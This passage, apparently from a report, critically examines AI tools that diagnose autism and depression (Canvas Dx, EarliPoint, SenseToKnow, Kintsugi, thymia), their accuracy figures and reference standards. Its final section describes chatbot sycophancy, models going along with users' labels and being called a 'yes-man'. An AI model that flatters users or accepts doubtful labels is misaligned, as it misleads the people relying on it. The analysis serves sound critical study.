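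The psychiatrist Moncrieff (2026), in *The Fonagy Report*, calls the review a missed opportunity to challenge the "neurodevelopmental narrative". But the National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a mental health group run by people who have used services, welcomed it. NSUN's *Putting ‘overdiagnosis’ to bed* (2026) calls the whole debate a distraction from people's distress. The group took the review as proof that there is no widespread overdiagnosis of mental ill health, which overstates the result, because the review failed to find widespread overdiagnosis but did not show that there isn't any.

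Several autism researchers had already objected to the interim report that spring. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim report on rise in conditions such as ADHD*, Monique Botha argues that the review treated rising diagnoses as suspicious without properly accounting for the many people, especially women and girls, whom clinicians had overlooked. Rachel Moseley disputes the stable figure of about 1% from the main survey of English adults. Moseley thinks 2% is more realistic because the survey relies on assessments that miss women. If so, many of the new diagnoses are correct. The National Autistic Society complained that the review was fuelling a polarised debate while autistic people's needs went unmet.

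Uta Frith, who has studied autism for decades, suggests in the same collection that there may be two overlapping categories. The stable rate could reflect a biological category, while the rising number of diagnoses could reflect a social one. This is speculative, but if it is right, software trained on clinics' diagnoses will have learned a mixture of both categories.

The executive summary of the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) recommends a "needs-led plus diagnosis" system, in which people get support before, during and after an assessment. This is the review's main proposal, and it is meant to make the diagnostic boundary matter less. Diagnosis would remain available, since many people find it essential to treatment or to understanding themselves. The charity Autistica's *A New Path Ahead* (2026) had proposed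 something similar, with a person's strengths and support needs assessed separately from any diagnosis. The review also recommends tighter control of assessments. King's College London's *King's experts contribute to independent review into mental health conditions* lists recommendations to bring every ADHD and autism assessment under the health regulator and to ban advertising of NHS-funded assessments to the public.

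### Canvas Dx and the children who get no result

Canvas Dx comes from Cognoa, the company that licensed the emotion-reading glasses. A doctor can prescribe it for a child aged 18 to 72 months when a parent or clinician is worried about the child's development. The parent answers a questionnaire in about five minutes and uploads two short home videos. An analyst watches the videos and answers set questions about the child's behaviour, and the doctor completes a third questionnaire. The software only combines these three sets of answers.

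The software uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by those before it. The result is positive, negative or indeterminate. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* explains that the software returns "indeterminate" when the answers don't support a confident prediction.

The FDA authorised Canvas Dx in 2021 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. According to *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised psychiatric products, the agency cleared a further submission in 2025 through the 510(k) route. That route requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

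The main evidence is a trial with 425 children, described in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*. The reference standard was a diagnosis on which at least two independent specialists agreed, and by that standard 29% of the children were autistic. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Specialists' diagnosis | Positive | Negative | No result | Total |
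|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 63 | 1 | 58 | 122 |
| Not autistic | 15 | 56 | 232 | 303 |
| Total | 78 | 57 | 290 | 425 |

The device gave no result for 68% of the children, and its headline accuracy figures leave them out. Among the children who got a result, it correctly identified 63 of the 64 autistic children, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and 56 of the 71 non-autistic children, a specificity of 78.9%. Among all the children, it identified 63 of the 122 who were autistic, or 52%, and ruled out autism in only 18% of the others.

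A device that admits uncertainty is safer than one that guesses, and the trial report describes the indeterminate result as a deliberate safeguard, so it would be unfair to treat every missing result as a mistake. *App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics of Available Digital Biomarkers for Autism*, a review of such products, puts Canvas Dx's positive predictive value at only 20%. It applies the standard formula to the figures for all 425 children, which counts each non-autistic child without a result as wrongly flagged. In fact, 63 of the 78 positive results were right, or 81%. The main drawback of an indeterminate result is that the family still has to join the queue for a specialist.

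Cognoa later adjusted the thresholds so that more children would get a result. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* summarises data from 254 children whose doctors had prescribed the device. Of these, 63% got a result, and the positive predictive value was 92%, up from 81% in the trial. Most of that rise reflects a higher proportion of autistic children. The published figures imply that about 69% of the children who got a result were autistic, compared with 47% in the trial, and the trial's sensitivity and specificity would have produced a predictive value of 91% in such a group. It is more impressive that the device gave results to almost twice the share of children without losing accuracy.

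The report that accompanies an indeterminate result now includes a level of "low", "moderate" or "high", which parents could easily misread. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) describes the 261 children whose data Cognoa used to set the levels. Specialists diagnosed autism in 5% of those at the "low" level, 25% at "moderate" and 35% at "high", so nearly two-thirds of the children with a "high indeterminate" result were not autistic.

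Resnik and colleagues also tried the device on 28 children at a hospital in Washington, DC. It gave a result for 22 of them and agreed with the specialist on 20 of those. Only five of the 22 were not autistic, which is too few to estimate specificity well. The clinicians also completed one of the device's questionnaires and said that using it gave them better insight during visits, so their diagnoses may not have been fully independent of it.

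### EarliPoint and the cases clinicians were unsure of

EarliPoint, from EarliTec Diagnostics, relies much less on anyone's description of the child. A toddler watches about 12 minutes of short videos of social scenes, such as children playing together, while a camera records the direction of the child's gaze 120 times a second. On average, autistic toddlers look less at faces and at the moments in a scene that hold other children's attention. The software compares the child's gaze with patterns from earlier groups of children and reports whether it is consistent with autism.

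The FDA cleared EarliPoint in 2022 through the 510(k) route, with Canvas Dx as the existing device for comparison. The clearance was for children aged 16 to 30 months in specialist clinics, according to *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning*.

A team led by Warren Jones and Ami Klin, who co-founded the company behind EarliPoint, first tested the method on 1,089 children. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports a sensitivity of 81.9% and a specificity of 89.9% in the group they used to develop it, and 80.6% and 82.3% in a second group. They then ran the pivotal study with 475 toddlers at six specialist clinics. Clinicians made each diagnosis using standard assessments, without seeing the eye-tracking result. Sensitivity fell to 71.0% and specificity to 80.7%. Some decline is normal when researchers test a method on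 new children at new clinics.

The clinicians also recorded how certain they were, which is unusual and very useful. They were certain about 335 of the children. When the researchers counted only those children, the device looked considerably better:

| Children counted | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Clinicians certain | 335 | 78.0% | 85.4% |
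| Clinicians uncertain (implied) | 140 | about 56% | about 68% |

The last row follows from the other two. When the clinicians were unsure, the device agreed with them about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

This could be because the device is worse at hard cases, because the clinicians got some of those cases wrong, or because some of the children are so close to the boundary that neither answer is really correct. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its standard for accuracy was the clinicians' best judgement, even when they doubted it themselves. Researchers could learn more by reassessing the 140 children at age six or seven and checking whether the clinicians or the device had better predicted how they turned out.

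The higher figures validly measure how well the device matches clear diagnoses. But paediatricians rarely need help with clear cases, and almost 30% of the children in these clinics were not clear cases.

It is also unclear how specific the signal is to autism. *Development and Validation of a Short Version Eye‐Tracking Paradigm* notes that gaze scores in the EarliPoint research varied with children's social and cognitive development as well as with their diagnosis. A child who looks away from faces may be autistic or may have a more general delay. This weakens the case for gaze as a marker of autism, though a measure of general development could still be useful to a clinician. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* lists practical problems that can also affect the result, such as poor calibration, differences in hardware and toddlers who won't co-operate. It concludes that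 eye tracking should support a clinical diagnosis instead of replacing it.

### What agreement with specialists carries over

Both pivotal studies tested whether a device agreed with specialists, so a perfect score would mean that it diagnosed autism in the same children as those specialists did. Specialists' diagnoses are a more reliable standard for autism than for many other psychiatric conditions. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians who separately assessed the same child agreed about autism with a kappa of 0.69, far higher than for depression. Even at that level of agreement, many children's diagnoses would depend on which clinician they saw.

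The trial of Canvas Dx required two specialists to agree on a diagnosis. This makes the reference standard more consistent, but it hides disagreements between specialists.

A device can also miss the same people its specialists miss. Moseley cites a study in which the ADOS-2, a standard assessment where a clinician observes a person during set activities, was 2.5 times more likely to miss autism in women already known to be autistic than in men. The bias may be different in toddlers, but researchers commonly use the ADOS-2 when making the reference diagnosis. When developers report that a device works equally well for boys and girls, they mean that it finds the same share of the girls clinicians diagnosed as of the boys. If the clinicians missed some autistic girls, a device that also missed them would be scored as correct.

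Because these devices are always tested on whether a child has autism, their accuracy figures can't show whether autism is one condition. A device that detects all four of Litman and colleagues' groups could have the same overall score as one that does very well on three and poorly on the fourth. Developers could check for uneven performance by reporting results separately for children who have a developmental delay or little language and for children who have neither.

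### Screening every toddler

SenseToKnow, an app from Geraldine Dawson and colleagues at Duke University, is meant for a much wider group of children. A toddler watches short videos on a phone or tablet and plays a bubble-popping game. The camera records where the child looks, how they move and whether they turn when somebody calls their name. Software then calculates a score for how likely autism is. *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* (Musich, 2025) summarises a study in which 620 families used the app at home. Compared with clinicians' diagnoses, the app had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 93.3%, and it identified some autistic children whom the usual parent questionnaire had missed.

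Musich calls such measurements objective, which is true of the recording of a child's gaze or movement. The score is less objective because the software learned to recognise autism from videos that clinicians had labelled.

As with dyslexia screening, the share of flags that are right depends on how common the condition is. Clinicians diagnosed autism in 221 of the 475 children in EarliPoint's pivotal study, or 46.5%, which is far above the rate in any ordinary group of toddlers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2025 that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds was autistic, and the English estimate for young people is 1.2%. This is what would happen among 1,000 children if sensitivity stayed at 71.0% and specificity at 80.7%:

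| Rate of autism | Autistic children flagged | Other children flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.5% (the study) | 330 of 465 | 103 of 535 | 76% |
| 3.2% (US estimate) | 23 of 32 | 187 of 968 | 11% |
| 1.2% (English estimate) | 9 of 12 | 191 of 988 | 4% |

Specificity would probably be higher among ordinary toddlers, who should be easier to identify as non-autistic than the study's non-autistic children, who were at a specialist clinic because of some concern. But even with a specificity of 95%, only about a third of the children flagged would be autistic at the US rate. EarliTec's clearance was for specialist clinics, so the company isn't proposing to test everyone, but the example shows why a health system should not assume that the device could be used that way.

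At the US autism rate, and with the accuracy found in the home study, about 29% of the children SenseToKnow flags would be autistic. That may be acceptable for a screening test if a careful assessment follows, but it would also send more than twice as many non-autistic children as autistic ones to clinics that already have long waiting lists.

### Clear cases and near-perfect scores

Accuracy figures for autism software are often much higher than any of these. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity Using Retinal Photographs* (2023), Kim, Hong and colleagues trained and tested a neural network to distinguish autistic from typically developing children and adolescents. They used photographs of the back of the eye from 958 participants in Seoul, half from each group. On photographs not used in training, the network's sensitivity and specificity were both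 100%.

No behavioural assessment of autism matches the network's perfect score, and specialists don't always agree with each other. Perfect agreement with an imperfect reference standard is a reason to suspect that the network found a shortcut. The researchers photographed the autistic children between April and October 2022, but took the comparison photographs from hospital records going back to 2007. If cameras, settings or staff changed over those years, the network could have learned to recognise when a picture was taken. It still scored perfectly when the researchers showed it only a tenth of each image, around the optic nerve. The researchers thought this pointed to a real difference in that area, which is possible, but differences in lighting or image processing could also remain in the cropped images.

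Even without a shortcut, the choice of children would have raised the score, an effect methodologists call spectrum bias. For example, a device might correctly flag 95% of children with obvious autism but only 60% of those with subtle signs, and wrongly flag 5% of typical children but 35% of those with a language delay or ADHD. A study that compared children with obvious autism to typical children would report a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. In a clinic where half of the autistic children had subtle signs and all the non-autistic children had a language delay or ADHD, the same device would have a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 65%.

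SenseToKnow has a milder version of this problem. An earlier study, *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, tested the app on 475 toddlers at routine check-ups. Of these, 49 were autistic and another 98 had a developmental delay without autism. The abstract reports a sensitivity of 87.8% and a positive predictive value of 40.6%, but those figures can be reproduced only by leaving out the children with delays. *App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics* includes all the children and reports a sensitivity of 81.6% and a positive predictive value of 32.5%.

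Such figures can fall a long way in later testing, as they did for Cognoa's Canvas Dx. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that the company's early research claimed 99.9% accuracy from just 7 of the 93 items in a standard interview with parents. The diagnosis being predicted came from the same interview, so the result mainly showed that a few of the questions could reproduce the result of the whole interview. When Cognoa tested the finished product on children with developmental concerns and had independent specialists diagnose them, 19% of the positive results were wrong.

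### The case for using the devices

The best argument for these devices is that the alternative is often a long wait. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements* reports that 80% of parents of autistic children had concerns by the time their child was two, but the median age of diagnosis in the United States is four to five. Families with low incomes or in rural areas wait longer. At the hospital where Resnik and colleagues work, the wait for an autism assessment was more than 12 months. Botha writes that some people in Britain will wait between two and eight years.

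*Systematic Review of Autism in Women* reports that children in the prescription data for Canvas Dx got a diagnosis more than two years earlier than the US average. That comparison overstates the device's benefit, since doctors can't prescribe it to anyone over six. But a family doctor who can confirm a clear case without a specialist will save that family time, and for a two-year-old, a year is a large part of the period when help with communication might matter most.

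The benefit depends on what happens after the diagnosis. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, found too little evidence to judge whether screening young children for autism does more good than harm when nobody has raised a concern. The evidence is better that help can start before a diagnosis. In an Australian trial published in 2021, Whitehouse and colleagues randomly assigned 103 babies with early signs of autism to usual care or to a programme that used video to help parents read and respond to their baby's signals. At age three, 3 of the 45 children still in the programme group met the criteria for autism, compared with 9 of 44 in the usual-care group. These numbers are small, but families didn't need a diagnosis to take part.

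That trial fits the English reviewers' view that support should follow need. If services worked that way, a device that only classified children as "autistic" or "not autistic" would be less valuable, and one that described a child's language and social development would be more valuable. Canvas Dx already gives doctors a profile of the child's strengths and difficulties, and EarliPoint provides separate scores for social disability, verbal ability and non-verbal ability.

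In much of the United States, insurers will pay for intensive therapy only after an autism diagnosis, and English schools often ask for one before they provide help. In these places a diagnosis has clinical utility, in Kendell and Jablensky's sense, even if researchers eventually divide autism into several conditions. It also prompts clinicians to check for problems that often accompany autism, such as epilepsy, poor sleep and anxiety.

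## Software that detects depression from speech and text

Depression is far more common than autism, but clinicians agree much less about who has it. In the DSM-5 field trials, pairs of clinicians reached a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, compared with 0.69 for autism. Companies have nevertheless trained software to detect depression from a short voice recording, and researchers have tried to detect mental illness from social media posts.

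### Why a common diagnosis can be a weak target

Suppose that each of two clinicians diagnoses major depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. With a kappa of 0.28, they will agree about roughly 70 patients, but the second will diagnose depression in only about 15 of the 30 patients the first diagnosed. Software that copied the first clinician perfectly would therefore have a sensitivity of about 50% if the second clinician's diagnoses were the reference standard.

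Regier and colleagues, who reported the field trials in 2013, classed this level of agreement as "questionable". It may understate what clinicians can achieve, because researchers who follow a scripted interview usually agree more often. Many of the patients also had several conditions at once, so two clinicians could agree that someone was unwell and still choose different diagnoses. The result is still relevant to software for ordinary clinics, because it has to work alongside the clinicians there.

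The diagnosis also covers people with very different symptoms. To be diagnosed with major depression, a person must have at least five of the DSM's nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations qualify. Some of the nine cover opposites, such as sleeping too little and too much. Shani and Stade (2025) point out in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* that two patients with major depression may not share a single symptom. One could have low mood, insomnia and three other symptoms, while the other has loss of interest, oversleeping and the remaining three.

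*Depression Is Not a Consistent Syndrome* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) reports 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients in a large American treatment study. This is more than the 227 symptom combinations that meet the DSM's criteria for depression, because Fried and Nesse split some of the DSM's symptoms into several separate ones. The most common profile described only 1.8% of the patients, and 501 profiles belonged to one patient each.

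Depression could be a single illness even though patients have many different symptom profiles. People with flu also have different mixtures of fever, cough and aching, but a laboratory can test them all for the same virus, and there is no such test for depression. The variety is a problem for voice software either way, because the software has to put slow, exhausted patients in the same category as agitated ones, who may sound very different.

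The case for keeping the diagnosis is mainly practical. Kinney (2026) reports that depression affects 332 million people and that antidepressants and psychotherapy help many of them, although 30% to 40% still have symptoms after standard first treatments. Researchers know this because they use the diagnosis to choose whom to study. For example, a trial of a brain-stimulation device that the FDA recently approved enrolled 174 people with major depression, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). Participants also had to score at least 16 on a standard severity scale, so the researchers did not rely on the diagnosis alone. People suffer wherever the boundary of the diagnosis is drawn, and a label that leads someone to effective treatment is clinically useful.

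### From a questionnaire to a yes or no

Developers usually train voice software on scores from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with one question for each of the DSM's nine symptoms of depression, rather than on clinicians' diagnoses, because interviews are expensive. People report how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. A typical developer collects a recording and a PHQ-9 from each person, labels everyone who scores 10 or more as depressed, and trains a model to predict that label.

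The developer loses information at every step. A recording lasts about a minute, but the PHQ-9 questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, so someone who has felt bad for most of that time may sound cheerful if recorded on a good day. The answers depend on how well people understand their own state and how much they want to reveal. Shani and Stade cite evidence that such questionnaires can pick up anxiety or general distress as well as depression. The PHQ-9 also leaves out some symptoms associated with depression, such as self-dislike and low libido.

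The cut-off discards more information. If two people give identical answers, except that one has slept badly on "several days" and the other on "more than half the days", the first might score 9 and the second 10. The model is then trained to classify the first as not depressed, along with someone who scored 0, and the second as depressed, along with someone who scored 27. Shani and Stade note that people often cross such thresholds from one week to the next, so the two could easily have swapped labels a week later.

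If depression scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the middle to create a yes-or-no label reduces their correlation with anything else by about 20%. A voice feature that correlates 0.55 with the full score will correlate only about 0.44 with the label, so the model has a weaker pattern to learn from.

Adding up the answers loses information too, even without a cut-off. Here are two invented people who both score 12:

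| Symptom | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 3 | 0 |
| Low mood | 3 | 0 |
| Poor sleep | 0 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 0 | 3 |
| Appetite problems | 0 | 3 |
| Feeling like a failure | 2 | 0 |
| Poor concentration | 2 | 0 |
| Restlessness or slowness | 0 | 3 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both people get the training label "depressed", but only the first has the symptoms of major depression. Someone should ask the first person about suicide soon. The second reports neither low mood nor loss of interest, so does not meet the DSM criteria for the diagnosis, and an overactive thyroid could explain all four of their symptoms.

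### Kintsugi's test on 4,456 voices

Kintsugi, a Californian start-up, built one of the best-known products of this kind. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) describe the product's largest published test in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. The company recruited people through social media, paid them $5, and asked them to complete the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and talk for at least 25 seconds answering "How was your day?" The researchers excluded most of the 85,530 people who enrolled, mainly because they didn't meet the study's requirements. They then trained the software on 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others.

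The software gives each voice a score between 0 and 1. It reports signs of depression above 0.5631 and no signs below 0.4449, and recommends further evaluation for anyone in between. These are the results for people who got a definite answer, with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as the reference standard:

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
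| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% |

The software missed about four in ten of the men who scored above the cut-off. Among people who scored below it, the software was also less likely to flag men than women, so it seems to have associated male voices with not being depressed. Mazur and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, because depression is less common in men and the training data contained far fewer men than women. Women, by contrast, were 69.4% of the people tested but 77.6% of those it wrongly flagged, according to their supplementary tables.

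As with Canvas Dx, the headline figures leave out people who got no definite result, 920 of the 4,456 tested. The published percentages imply that the software was correct for about 58% of everyone tested.

Just over 45% of the participants scored above the cut-off, probably because people with depression are more likely to volunteer for a study of it. Mazur and colleagues compare this with a rate of 8.6% for major depressive episodes in the United States. If 1,000 people had that lower rate of depression, the software would correctly flag 61 of the 86 people with depression and wrongly flag 242 of the other 914, so only about 20% of its flags would be right.

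Even that assumes that the questionnaire is always right. Mazur and colleagues report that the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 88% in screening for depression. If the software's mistakes in predicting questionnaire results are unrelated to the questionnaire's mistakes about depression, the software's sensitivity for depression itself would be about 66% and its specificity about 68%, and 16% of its flags would be right. The software could do better if voices reveal something about depression that people leave out of their answers, but only a comparison with clinicians' interviews could show that.

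Mazur and colleagues describe the voice as a purely physiological measure, "not dependent on patient or clinician interpretation". As with SenseToKnow's measurements of toddlers, this is true only of the recording, because the software learned from people's own answers which voices sound depressed.

The best argument for the software is that doctors seldom ask about depression. By one estimate that Mazur and colleagues cite, doctors screen for it at fewer than 4% of primary care visits. Even a mediocre test could find depressed people whom nobody would otherwise have asked, if it ran during every phone call. But a clinic could instead send patients the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that takes a few minutes and whose score the software tries to predict. The software is therefore useful mainly for people who won't fill in a form. A trial could test whether more of them get treatment when a nurse sees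 the software's results.

### What happened to Kintsugi and its rivals

Kintsugi had planned a more convincing test, which TrialX's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes as a study of up to 1,000 American adults that would compare the software's results with a clinician's diagnosis from a structured interview. In slides for an FDA advisory committee, Kintsugi said it had validated the software this way in a blinded study. The same slides promote the software as "language-agnostic, and invisible to the patient". A patient who doesn't know about the test can't refuse it or correct the result, though invisibility may be convenient in a busy clinic.

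The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Kintsugi's application was still "upcoming" when the committee met in November 2025. The company planned to use the De Novo route, as Canvas Dx had, but it had shut down by mid-February 2026. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi spent four years in discussions with the FDA and $16 million on regulatory work without filing the application.

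The FDA neither authorised nor rejected Kintsugi's depression-detection software, although the founder's farewell message, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, could suggest that it was authorised. In it, Chang writes that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance" and blames timing, luck and a distressed market for its closure. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, states that Kintsugi failed to secure clearance.

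Kintsugi released its work for anyone to use, including a newer model trained on about 35,000 speakers. Its documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, calls the model "clinical-grade" but gives no results from the study with clinicians' interviews. It also says the model is intended only for English, which is hard to reconcile with "language-agnostic". The developers trained this model to predict a continuous score that rises with the PHQ-9, instead of a yes-or-no label. But the model can also convert the score into three levels, and the lowest, "no depression", covers everyone with a PHQ-9 of 9 or less, so a person who scored 9 is again grouped with a person who scored 0.

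Other companies are still promoting voice analysis. In *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch*, published in November 2026, O'Connell (2026), chief executive of the rival vendor Canary Speech, forecast that it would move into hospital safety. A company seeking FDA authorisation for a voice test for depression has few precedents to follow. The authorised diagnostic aids that officials mentioned at the 2025 meeting were for ADHD and autism, and new kinds may need the De Novo route, according to the agency's slides (FDA, 2025). Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found that the agency had published no guidance following the meeting as of 29 September 2026.

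### Models trained on people who announce a diagnosis

Researchers who work with text often have even weaker labels than a PHQ-9 score. They may have posts from thousands of people who haven't completed a questionnaire, so some researchers count people as depressed if they belong to a depression forum or have written "I have depression". Software trained this way could assess people who never asked for a diagnosis.

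Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call this sort of shortcut "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complicated construct to fit whatever data are convenient. Forum membership is easy to record, but a member may be a worried parent or a student writing an essay, and many people with depression never mention it online.

In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala and colleagues (2019) tested whether models trained to detect schizophrenia from social media work on diagnosed patients. They used three signals of illness: links to accounts about schizophrenia, a public statement of having the diagnosis, and a public statement that clinicians had judged to be genuine. Models trained on these signals did well on new people chosen in the same way, but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia.

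Ernala and colleagues attribute the failure to biased samples and uncertainty about what the signals measure. People who announce a diagnosis may write about it often, perhaps to raise awareness, so a model can identify them by recognising discussion of schizophrenia, but it can miss a patient who posts about football and family. The experiment doesn't show that models for depression fail equally badly. However, researchers have chosen people for those models in similar ways, and a test on people chosen the same way would not reveal the problem.

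Low, Mair and colleagues (2024) object in *Text Psychometrics* that psychologists would not publish a questionnaire without checking whether it gives stable results and differs from measures of other things, but researchers usually test a language model only on whether it reproduces the labels people gave the text. They describe one study that tested a text-based measure of paranoia more thoroughly. The measure gave similar results on different occasions, agreed with clinicians' ratings of paranoia, and did not rise with anxiety or depression. The last two results are the convergent and discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for in 1959.

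### Three criticisms and their remedies

Shani and Stade of Stanford University make three criticisms of research that uses computers to predict mental illness. Researchers often use unvalidated measures, such as forum membership. They divide people into two categories when most psychological problems vary by degree. They also study one disorder at a time, although disorders overlap.

The first remedy is to use a clinician's structured interview or, failing that, a well-tested questionnaire. Kintsugi's published study used such a questionnaire, which already made it better than much of the research on social media. The second remedy is to predict how severe someone's symptoms are and divide people into categories later. Shani and Stade support this with evidence that mild depression, below the DSM's threshold, also impairs people's lives. Statistical tests of whether depression is a distinct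 category or varies by degree usually support the latter.

The third remedy is to measure problems that several disorders share, such as avoidance or negative emotion. Someone with one anxiety disorder is six times more likely than other people to have another, and treatment for post-traumatic stress often also relieves depression. A model that seems to detect depression may therefore be detecting something broader.

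Shani and Stade acknowledge that these remedies take money and time. Researchers may need more participants than they can afford to interview, and recordings of clinical interviews are hard to share without revealing who is speaking. Shani and Stade recommend an "n+1" approach, in which each project improves its measurement by one step. For instance, a team planning to write its own question about anxiety could use a tested one instead. They also suggest reusing interviews that clinics already record, because these contain both natural speech and a clinician's assessment.

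People who build and study such tools share some of these doubts. Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, interviewed 102 people in 2023 about software that infers mental states from data collected by phones, cameras and wearable devices. The interviewees included 21 developers, 20 clinicians and 21 scholars of ethics, law and policy. Members of all three groups warned that the diagnoses and assessments used to validate the software were poorly grounded.

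One of the scholars asked, "What are we training to? Are we training to a PHQ-9?" The same scholar pointed out that psychiatry has no equivalent of the biopsy, which can show whether software read a breast cancer scan correctly. Developers worried more than the other groups about unreliable data, such as readings from a loosely worn watch. Better sensors would solve that problem but would not settle what the readings should predict.

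### Do symptom scores work better?

The London company thymia has tried two of the remedies together. *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 30,135 people who read a fable aloud and described their mood over the past two weeks. Five of the six authors worked for thymia. The system first estimates each symptom of depression and anxiety separately from the sound and timing of the speech, and usually from the words too. A Bayesian network, which represents how symptoms and conditions make one another more or less likely, then combines the estimates into an overall probability.

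Norbury and colleagues report the results as an AUC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the label than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.842 for the overall depression label and lower for every individual symptom, ranging from 0.67 for poor concentration to 0.80 for low mood.

This doesn't mean that symptoms are the wrong target, because one answer on a questionnaire contains more random error than a total of eight and is therefore harder for any system to predict. The depression label was also made easier to predict. People counted as depressed only if they scored 10 or more and also reported a mental health diagnosis, and as not depressed only if neither was true. That left 1,489 of the 2,431 people in the final test. But the AUC was 0.852 with a definition that used the DSM's symptoms and ignored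 past diagnoses, so dropping the mixed cases probably doesn't explain the good result.

The paper's main results don't show whether modelling the symptoms improves predictions, because they don't include a second system trained on the same recordings with only the yes-or-no label. They do show that combining several sources helps. For poor sleep, the three separate models had AUCs of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.68, and the network reached 0.71.

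Severity was harder to predict. The system's estimate had a correlation of 0.55 with the questionnaire total, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation. If the totals varied as much as those in Kintsugi's study, a typical error would be between 5 and 6 points. With errors that large, the system couldn't reliably tell a score of 9 from a score of 14. A severity score with a margin of error would show this uncertainty, which a yes-or-no result hides.

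The results also bear on whether the system separates depression from general distress. Its estimates of depression and anxiety each correlated 0.47 with how much people's symptoms disrupted their work and social lives. If the two scores predict this equally well, a clinic might learn nearly as much from a single distress score. To justify a separate score for each symptom, thymia would need to show, for example, that its sleep score correlates more strongly with people's answers about sleep than with their answers about mood.

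Even if symptom scores aren't more accurate, they let clinicians see what to correct. Norbury and colleagues give the example of a patient whose high probability of depression comes mainly from poor sleep and tiredness. The clinician learns that the patient has been up at night caring for a sick relative, removes sleep from the calculation and gets a new result. The clinician couldn't do this with a system that reports only "depressed". Symptom scores would help the second person in the table of equal scores, provided that the system estimated the symptoms correctly.

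More detailed results take longer to read and create more chances for error. Suppose a clinic turns eight symptom scores into eight flags, each with a specificity of 85%. If the errors were independent, a person with none of the symptoms would have a 73% chance of getting at least one false flag. In practice the errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower. Following up every flag could still take a clinician as much time as the software was supposed to save.

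A clinic also has to decide whom to call first, so it still needs a cut-off. Norbury and colleagues set theirs at a probability of 50%, where the published figures imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 87%. A continuous score lets the clinic choose its own cut-off. A service with plenty of nurses might call everyone above 30%, while one with a long waiting list might start at 70%. A developer who trains on a yes-or-no label has already made part of that decision without knowing anything about the clinic.

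Symptom scores can also omit the most important symptom. Norbury and colleagues used the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Their system can estimate how badly someone has been sleeping but not whether they are thinking about suicide, so a clinician still has to ask about that.

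## Chatbots that repeat a user's label, and what labels do to people

Software that detects depression has to learn the category from thousands of labelled recordings, but a general chatbot can take the category from the user. If a parent types "my daughter has PDA, how do I get her to school?", the model writes an answer to fit that label. Whether this does harm depends on how often the model flags doubtful labels and how labels affect the people who get them.

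### Questions that come with a label

A language model writes text that plausibly follows the user's message. Many people who write about PDA take the category for granted, so the model is likely to do the same. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This makes the model more likely to go along with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, several participants called their chatbot a "yes-man", and one wished it "would fight with me a little bit more".

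Parents also use labels for their children when they ask chatbots for advice. Good Inside, an app built around the advice of the psychologist Becky Kennedy, includes a chatbot called GiGi. In an App Store review, one parent describes asking it what to say to "my DFK son" when plans change at the last minute. DFK stands for "deeply feeling kid", Kennedy's term, which no diagnostic manual lists. The parent found the answer validating and practical.

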